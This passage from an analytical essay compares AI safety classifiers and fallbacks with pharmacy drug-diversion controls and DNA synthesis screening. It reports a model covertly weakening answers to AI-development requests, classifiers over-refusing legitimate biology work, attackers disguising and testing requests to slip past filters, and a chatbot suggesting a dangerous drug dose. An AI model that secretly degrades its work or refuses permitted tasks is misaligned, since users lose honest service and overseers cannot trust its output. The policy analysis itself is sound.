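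Anthropic gives two main reasons. First, its tests indicated that Fable 5 could significantly help someone trying to build a biological weapon, with abilities they could not find elsewhere. Second, legitimate biology often looks dangerous. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated the parts of a snake's venom that make its victims' blood pressure collapse. It takes time to build a classifier that can reliably tell such work from an attempt to make a poison. Anthropic estimates that waiting for a better one would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including the many people who never ask about biology.

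The broad classifier included what Anthropic calls a safety margin, which blocks requests that are very likely harmless but close to dangerous ones. The margin also helps catch disguised requests, which could easily get past a boundary drawn exactly where the danger starts.

On August 7 Anthropic narrowed the margin by consulting experts, rewriting the rules that define what the classifier should catch, describing harmless uses in much more detail, and retraining the classifier on new examples. In its testing, biology questions caused about 85% fewer fallbacks. Fable 5 could now explain lab results, help students and support doctors. It still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, which by then was Claude Opus 5.

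If the new classifier still catches what Anthropic always meant to block, at least 85% of the earlier fallbacks were false alarms by the company's standards. Anthropic says it checked that the classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but it doesn't say how many such requests get through.

The update did not help the people who had lost the most. It helped patients who want to understand a blood test, but Opus would probably have served them well all along. A scientist designing a new molecule has more use for the strongest model and, as Anthropic acknowledges, still couldn't use it. Kentucky's monitoring mandate spared the patients with the clearest need for opioids. The biology block does almost the reverse, because the work most likely to need Fable's extra ability is also the most likely to trigger the classifier.

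Anthropic hopes to solve this with verified access. When it later announced free and discounted subscriptions for scientists, it said that Fable models would continue to block professional biology and drug development. It also said that a program it was setting up with the US government had enrolled its first participants. In *Codex becoming unusable for biology and bioinf research?*, a researcher posting as csernab complained of similar trouble with OpenAI's tools, which had often blocked normal tasks such as fixing code and summarizing papers since the release of GPT-5.6. Csernab believed that OpenAI's program for verified biologists was available only in the United States, or at least hard for individuals to join. One forum post isn't enough to establish how common such blocks are, but the complaint is consistent with OpenAI's decision to open that program to organizations.

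Broad blocking will always affect many more honest users than malicious ones. Its supporters accept this because a few months may be enough to build better classifiers, set up verified access or strengthen defenses against disease. Meanwhile, honest users can still use the previous model, which was among the best in the world until the new one was released. This makes a broad block much easier to defend than a refusal that leaves them with no alternative.

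The argument for blocking weakens over time, because the harm to researchers grows with every experiment they delay and the block protects less as other models catch up. An earlier release probably justified two months of false alarms on everyday health questions. An open-ended block on professional biology is harder to justify unless verified access grows quickly, and the argument for it depends on Anthropic's own tests of how dangerous the model is. The DEA's emergency scheduling orders expire unless it extends them, but nothing comparable forces an AI company to reconsider a temporary block.

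### Limits that users couldn't see

Fable 5 also launched with a restriction, not shown to users, on requests related to frontier AI development, such as building the systems that train large models. According to Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, the model would still answer these requests but make its answers less effective. Anthropic disclosed this in a paragraph of the model's 319-page safety document and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

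Researchers found the paragraph within hours. Nathan Lambert, an open-model researcher, called it "appalling" to lose access in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House AI policy adviser, thought the policy made it more plausible that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behavior. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic was using its best model for AI research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same.

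Anthropic reversed the policy almost at once and apologized. In a statement quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), it explained that a visible safeguard takes time to build because it must withstand attackers probing it for weak points, while a hidden one could be narrower and cause very few false positives. After the change, flagged requests visibly fell back to Opus 4.8, and software that called the model directly received a reason for each refusal. Willison welcomed this but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether.

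A hidden limit is harder to probe, and 0.03% is a small share of requests, but a false alarm does more damage when the user doesn't know about it. Someone who sees a fallback notice can rephrase the question, use another tool or complain. Someone who gets a deliberately weakened answer may spend days building on it, like a pharmacy customer whose pills contain less of the drug than the label states. Anthropic's own customers, like those of unofficial resellers, now had some reason to wonder whether they were getting what they had paid for. Secrecy also prevents the complaints that would show the company where its classifier is wrong, which makes the claim of very few false positives hard for anyone to check.

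### Between yes and no

A pharmacist who doubts a prescription has several options besides filling or refusing it. AI companies have rough equivalents, though most are less reliable.

| A pharmacist can | An AI company can | Weakness of the AI version |
|---|---|---|
| Call the prescriber | Ask about the purpose of the work | A dishonest user can invent an answer, and most users have no institution to call |
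| Supply a few days' worth | Answer the general part of a question and leave out dangerous details | The user may get the rest by asking differently |
| Suggest a milder drug to the prescriber | Use a fallback | An expert may need exactly what the weaker model can't do |
| Counsel the patient | Explain the risks and suggest a safer approach | It does nothing to stop someone who intends harm |
| Refuse and explain why | Refuse and give the reason | An attacker learns what to change |

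Calling the prescriber is valuable because it brings in someone who knows the patient. American courts now expect it in some cases. In *Happel v. Wal-Mart Stores* (2002), a pharmacy's computer showed a warning that a customer was allergic to the drug she had been prescribed. The pharmacist overrode the warning, and the customer had an allergic reaction. The Illinois Supreme Court held that the pharmacist should have told her or telephoned the doctor, partly because either would have taken so little effort. The duty came from information the pharmacy already had, so the pharmacist didn't need to investigate the customer.

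An AI company could do something similar for organizations with verified access. For example, the person who oversees access at an organization in OpenAI's biology program could confirm in a few minutes that a flagged project is real. Asking an anonymous user to explain themselves is a much weaker check, though an answer that turns out to be false may be useful later.

Partial answers need care, because an incomplete warning can be worse than none. In *Cottam v. CVS Pharmacy* (2002), a pharmacy gave a customer a short list of side effects that left out a serious one. The highest court in Massachusetts held that a pharmacy that takes on warning customers must warn them completely.

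ChatGPT made a related mistake in May 2025, when Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student, asked it if Xanax would relieve nausea caused by kratom, a plant-based drug. It warned that the combination was dangerous, but suggested a dose anyway and offered more help. Nelson died hours later with both drugs and alcohol in his system, and his parents sued OpenAI a year afterwards. The warning may have made the dose seem like an expert's considered judgment. A better answer would have refused to give a dose, explained that the combination can stop a person's breathing and why, and urged him to call poison control or an ambulance.

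That answer would still have been more useful than a bare refusal. People who ask about drugs have often already decided to take them, and if a model won't discuss them, they may turn to an online forum. This is the reasoning behind harm reduction, which accepts that some people will use drugs and tries to make it less dangerous. Nobody has published a study of where people go after an AI model refuses a question about drugs, or of how they fare compared with people who get a careful answer. The argument is also strongest when the person asking is the one in danger. Someone who asks how to spread a virus is endangering other people, and advice on doing it safely would increase that danger.

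Evidence on counseling is promising but limited. *A Systematic Review of Pharmacists Using Motivational Interviewing and Patient Outcomes* includes a randomized trial in which pharmacists talked with patients for 30 to 45 minutes about their opioid use, and a patient navigator then followed up by phone. The odds of misuse were 87% lower than in the comparison group, but the trial had only 32 patients, so the true effect could easily be much smaller. *CTN-0138* describes a larger trial that will give pharmacists a tool for acting on risk scores by talking to patients. Talking to patients is a more sensible response to an uncertain score than refusing the prescription, because a patient who is wrongly flagged can still get the drug.

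### Appeals

A patient who loses a prescription because of a NarxCare score has no obvious place to complain. Bamboo Health's *NarxCare® and Patients* tells patients that their doctor can't correct a score. It advises them to contact the state's monitoring program if the underlying prescription records are wrong, and to talk to the doctor or pharmacist if the records are right but that person has used the score improperly. A cancer patient with accurate records and a misleading score therefore has to appeal to the person who refused them. Patients can also complain to the state medical board, but that is unlikely to help quickly enough for someone in pain.

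Fable 5's visible fallbacks let users know that something has happened, and programmers also get a reason. That is a good start, but a reason is only useful if someone can change the decision. People who qualify can use access programs. For everyone else, the usual remedy is to reword the question, which can make an honest user look evasive.

A company could review bans by hand, though it couldn't review every fallback. If it banned all 10,000 wrongly flagged users in the earlier example, half of them appealed, and each appeal took 15 minutes, one person could handle the appeals in about 31 weeks. The reviewer should see evidence that wasn't available to the classifier, such as the user's employer or published work, or the second decision will repeat the first.

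The company could also learn something about its mistakes from the share of appeals that succeed, but that share would leave out everyone who gave up. Independent researchers could help fill that gap using Lagisetty and colleagues' method. They could use ordinary accounts to send the company the kinds of questions that nurses, students and vaccine scientists really ask, then publish how many it blocked each month and how many of those refusals it reversed on appeal.

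## Differences between pills and model outputs

Pills are physical products, and people who misuse them usually harm themselves, whereas an AI model's outputs are information that someone may misuse to harm thousands of strangers. The two fields also differ in how gatekeepers make mistakes and in why people want what they are refused. Some lessons from drug diversion therefore apply to AI better than others.

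### Copying an answer

A pill is gone once someone takes it, so a pharmacist who dispenses 30 pills knows that at most 30 can reach someone else. A customer who wants more has to come back, which gives the pharmacist another chance to refuse. But whoever gets an answer from an AI model can copy it without limit, and can post it online for a million people who never deal with the company that runs the model.

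Limits on quantity work poorly for AI because answers can be copied. Production quotas and limits on cold medicine are based on the assumption that less supply means less misuse. An AI company can limit how many questions a user asks, but if one answer is a working attack on common software, the limit won't affect how many people use that attack. Refusing to give an answer also achieves very little once the answer is public or an open-weight model offers the same help.

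Copying matters less when the help depends on the user's situation. Someone trying to break into a particular network needs advice about what just happened there, and an answer written for somebody else may be useless. They have to keep returning to the model, much as a patient returns for refills, so reviewing accounts and withdrawing access can still work. If an answer is self-contained, nearly all of the protection has to come before the model gives it.

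Defenders can make copies too. Mozilla had to write each Firefox repair only once to protect everyone who installs it.

### One success in a thousand attempts

If a gatekeeper stops all but one in every 1,000 attempts at misuse, and each attempt is for a bottle of 30 pills, 1,000 attempts will divert an average of 30 pills out of 30,000, or 0.1%. That would be an excellent result for drug control, because the harm grows roughly with the amount diverted. The harm also falls mostly on the people who take the drugs, although the patients infected at Exeter Hospital were an exception.

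Some misuse of AI needs only one success to cause a catastrophe. If each attempt succeeds with probability *q*, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If *q* is one in 1,000, the gatekeeper's record, measured by volume, stays the same however many people try, but the chance of a catastrophe rises with the number who try.

| Attempts | Average share that gets through | Chance of at least one success |
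|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 5,000 | 0.1% | 99% |

A company can lower the chance that at least one attempt succeeds by reducing the number of attempts as well as by improving its classifier. If five groups make 200 attempts each, that chance is 63%. If the company could permanently ban each group after its first failure, there would be only five attempts and the chance would be 0.5%. Real bans are much easier to evade, but the example shows why it is worth linking the accounts of people who come back under new names.

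A gatekeeper is more likely to catch an attacker who needs many answers. If a project takes 200 answers and reviewers have a 2% chance of noticing each one, the chance that all 200 escape notice is 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 2%. An attacker who needs only one answer escapes notice 98% of the time. The real chance that all 200 escape notice is probably higher than 2%, though, because a disguise that fools a reviewer once is likely to work again.

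A lot of cybercrime resembles drug diversion in that the damage comes from repetition. If a gang plans to extort money from 1,000 similar companies and an AI company stops it after 50, the AI company has prevented about 95% of the damage. Detection after the fact therefore helps, as does Florida's approach of going after the biggest operations first. But not all cyberattacks fit this pattern, since one successful attack on a power grid could harm many people in a day.

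Detection of a biological attack may come too late because the pathogen can keep spreading after the attacker is arrested. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), from the US think tank IFP, points out that even with the record-breaking rollout of COVID-19 vaccines, low-income countries waited more than two years for adequate coverage. Records of AI use can still help if someone reads them during the attacker's laboratory work, which may take weeks or months. An annual audit might find a corrupt pharmacy in time to do some good, but it could easily miss those weeks or months.

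### The same mistake everywhere

The United States has hundreds of thousands of prescribers, and a story that fools one may not fool the next. A hosted AI model is effectively a single gatekeeper for millions of customers, so a trick that works for one customer will often work for the rest.

If 1,000 doctors each have an independent 1% chance of believing a false story, about ten will believe it, and almost never more than 20. If 1,000 people instead tell the story to the same AI model, and the story has a 1% chance of working on it, then usually nobody succeeds, but occasionally all 1,000 do. The average is ten successes in both cases.

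For harm that adds up, the main difference is that the AI company's losses are less predictable. When one success is enough to cause the harm, the single model is safer than the group of doctors against this story, since at least one doctor will almost certainly believe it. But attackers can invent other stories, test them with little effort and tell each other which ones work. The 63% figure therefore applies better to 1,000 different methods than to 1,000 repetitions of one method, although a model's answers vary enough that repetition sometimes helps.

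Doctors can share a bad habit too. Emergency doctors in Kentucky often gave opioids for back pain and headaches before the state's mandate. Changing that habit took a law and the cooperation of thousands of people, whereas Anthropic could narrow Fable 5's biology block for all users with one update.

Developers of the software that checks orders for synthetic DNA have shown how quickly a shared flaw can be repaired. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes a test from October 2025 in which researchers used AI to redesign dangerous proteins so that some of these programs no longer recognized them. The same researchers helped develop a patch, and in a second attempt the patched software missed only 3% of the malicious orders. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* then tested four patched programs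 on shorter fragments. Two detected them reliably without further changes, and upgrades improved the other two. However, a patch protects only the DNA suppliers that install it, whereas an AI company can replace the classifier on its own servers for all its users.

The case for a second gatekeeper still holds for model outputs, provided the two don't make the same mistakes. A pharmacist adds protection partly because they didn't hear the story the patient told the doctor. Two classifiers trained on the same examples may miss the same disguised request. Honest users also need gatekeepers that judge independently. A patient wrongly refused by one doctor can see another, but a biologist wrongly flagged by a classifier will get the same result from every copy of it, so being able to appeal to a human matters more.

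### Dependence and demand

A patient who takes opioids for long enough may need them to avoid withdrawal, which helps explain why some people turned to heroin after losing a prescription. Buprenorphine treatment can reduce that need, so a doctor who refuses to prescribe an opioid should often offer it. AI companies have nothing comparable to offer an extortion gang, which will still want money after a refusal.

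The warning against stopping a drug suddenly doesn't apply to attackers, because they won't suffer withdrawal if a company closes their accounts. The company therefore has no medical reason to reduce their access gradually, though it does have a reason to give honest researchers notice before removing a tool they depend on.

Attackers may respond to the risk of being caught, even if their aims stay the same. IFP compares DNA screening to LoJack, a hidden transmitter that lets police find stolen cars. Thieves couldn't tell which cars had one, and IFP reports that car theft fell sharply in cities where fewer than 2% of cars had the device. Criminals who want money may be easier to deter than people with an addiction, because they can choose a safer crime. Someone planning mass murder may accept a long prison sentence but would still want to avoid arrest before the attack.

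An AI company can use this kind of uncertainty without repeating Anthropic's mistake of secretly weakening answers. It can tell all its users that it reviews suspicious conversations, but not which signs lead to a review.

### DNA suppliers as a second gatekeeper

To turn a dangerous answer about biology into a weapon, someone still has to make the organism, which often requires synthetic DNA. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes DNA synthesis as the step where a digital design becomes a physical molecule, and therefore a natural place for a safeguard. A DNA supplier can see who the customer is and which sequence they want, whereas an order for petri dishes reveals almost nothing about its purpose.

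About 200 companies worldwide make gene-length DNA, according to IFP, with 33% in China, 25% in the United States and 11% in the European Union. Their checks also apply to people who planned an attack with an open-weight model. DNA suppliers therefore come closer than AI companies to meeting Kraakman's condition that wrongdoers can't simply go elsewhere.

For years, the United States relied on voluntary DNA screening. A 2024 framework tied screening to federal research funding but let suppliers vouch for their own compliance, and President Trump ordered a replacement in May 2025. The White House issued the new policy on November 5, 2026, and it takes full effect in October 2027. The main provisions below come from *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats.

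| Provision | Gap |
|---|---|
| Recipients of federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers | Privately funded buyers can go elsewhere |
| Certified suppliers must verify customers, screen orders of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA), report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years | Suppliers with only private customers don't need certification |
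| New benchtop machines, which make DNA inside a laboratory, must refuse jobs that an approved screening program hasn't authorized | Many older machines are already in use |
| The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets standards and tests screening programs and suppliers | The work depends on available funding |
| Violators can lose federal funding for up to five years | The threat means little to anyone who doesn't receive it |

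Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University describes the gap for older machines in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report on the policy. Gronvall also points out that there are many ways to alter DNA without synthesizing it from scratch. In the same report, Kevin Esvelt of MIT worries about people who divide an order among several suppliers. This is essentially doctor shopping, and the remedy would be similar, since someone has to combine the suppliers' records. IFP says work on a shared clearinghouse for such orders is at an early stage.

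Recognizing known dangerous sequences seems to be a smaller problem. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* reports that every screening program in a blinded NIST test detected more than 95% of the sequences of concern. But a good program can't stop an order if the supplier doesn't use it or if staff approve the order anyway. Epstein and colleagues describe a 2024 test in which 36 of 38 companies were willing to supply disguised DNA from which someone could reconstruct the 1918 influenza virus. An industry group called the test misleading because the companies knew that the orders came from people connected with prominent MIT laboratories. The objection is fair, but an attacker could also exploit a supplier's trust in a famous institution.

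Suppliers have mixed incentives, as pharmacies do. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* explains that the main means of enforcement in most jurisdictions is export-control law, which punishes only unlicensed shipments abroad. Checking customers also costs money, though IFP cites a study in which AI assistance cut the cost per customer from $14.04 to $1.18 without reducing accuracy.

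### How much a second gate adds

IFP's model of an attacker choosing among suppliers suggests that screening does little until more than half of suppliers do it. IFP wants at least 80% of suppliers to screen their orders and customers, and 90% to recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. As a rough illustration, if 80% of suppliers screened and each caught 90% of dangerous orders, an attacker who picked a supplier at random would have a 28% chance of success. An attacker who knew which suppliers didn't screen could choose one of those.

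For this reason, IFP warns against publishing lists of suppliers that screen. The new US policy makes that advice hard to follow, because researchers have to know which suppliers are certified. Some uncertified suppliers may still screen, but a law that covered the whole market would protect more people and reveal less. Bills in both houses of Congress would move toward such coverage, and the European Union is considering mandatory screening. Hopkins (2026) notes in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that American purchasing rules could also spread screening abroad. IFP spoke to at least one German supplier that had already adopted a better screening program because its customers wanted to qualify for US research grants.

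Even an imperfect second gate can help a lot. Suppose 1,000 attackers each have a one in 1,000 chance of getting past an AI company's gate, and any who succeed then have the 28% chance of getting their DNA. The chance that at least one passes both gates is about 24%, compared with 63% for the AI company's gate alone. This assumes that the gates fail independently, which may be too generous. A well-funded group with a convincing front company might get past both, and an AI model that helps to design a dangerous sequence might also help to disguise it.

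The need for laboratory skill is another obstacle, though probably a shrinking one. IFP describes a trial in which 153 biology novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks, some of them with access to AI models from mid-2025. The models didn't substantially help novices complete the full set of tasks needed to synthesize a virus, but the group with AI did better on 16 of 17 individual tasks. Models have improved a lot since then, and Anthropic's tests of Fable 5 were much less reassuring, so the trial is weak evidence that a lack of skill would stop a novice today.

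Cybercriminals face fewer obstacles of this kind. They need a target with an unpatched weakness, and thieves have to turn what they steal into money. But they don't have to order a distinctive material from one of about 200 companies, so preventing attacks depends more on AI companies and the people who fix vulnerable software.
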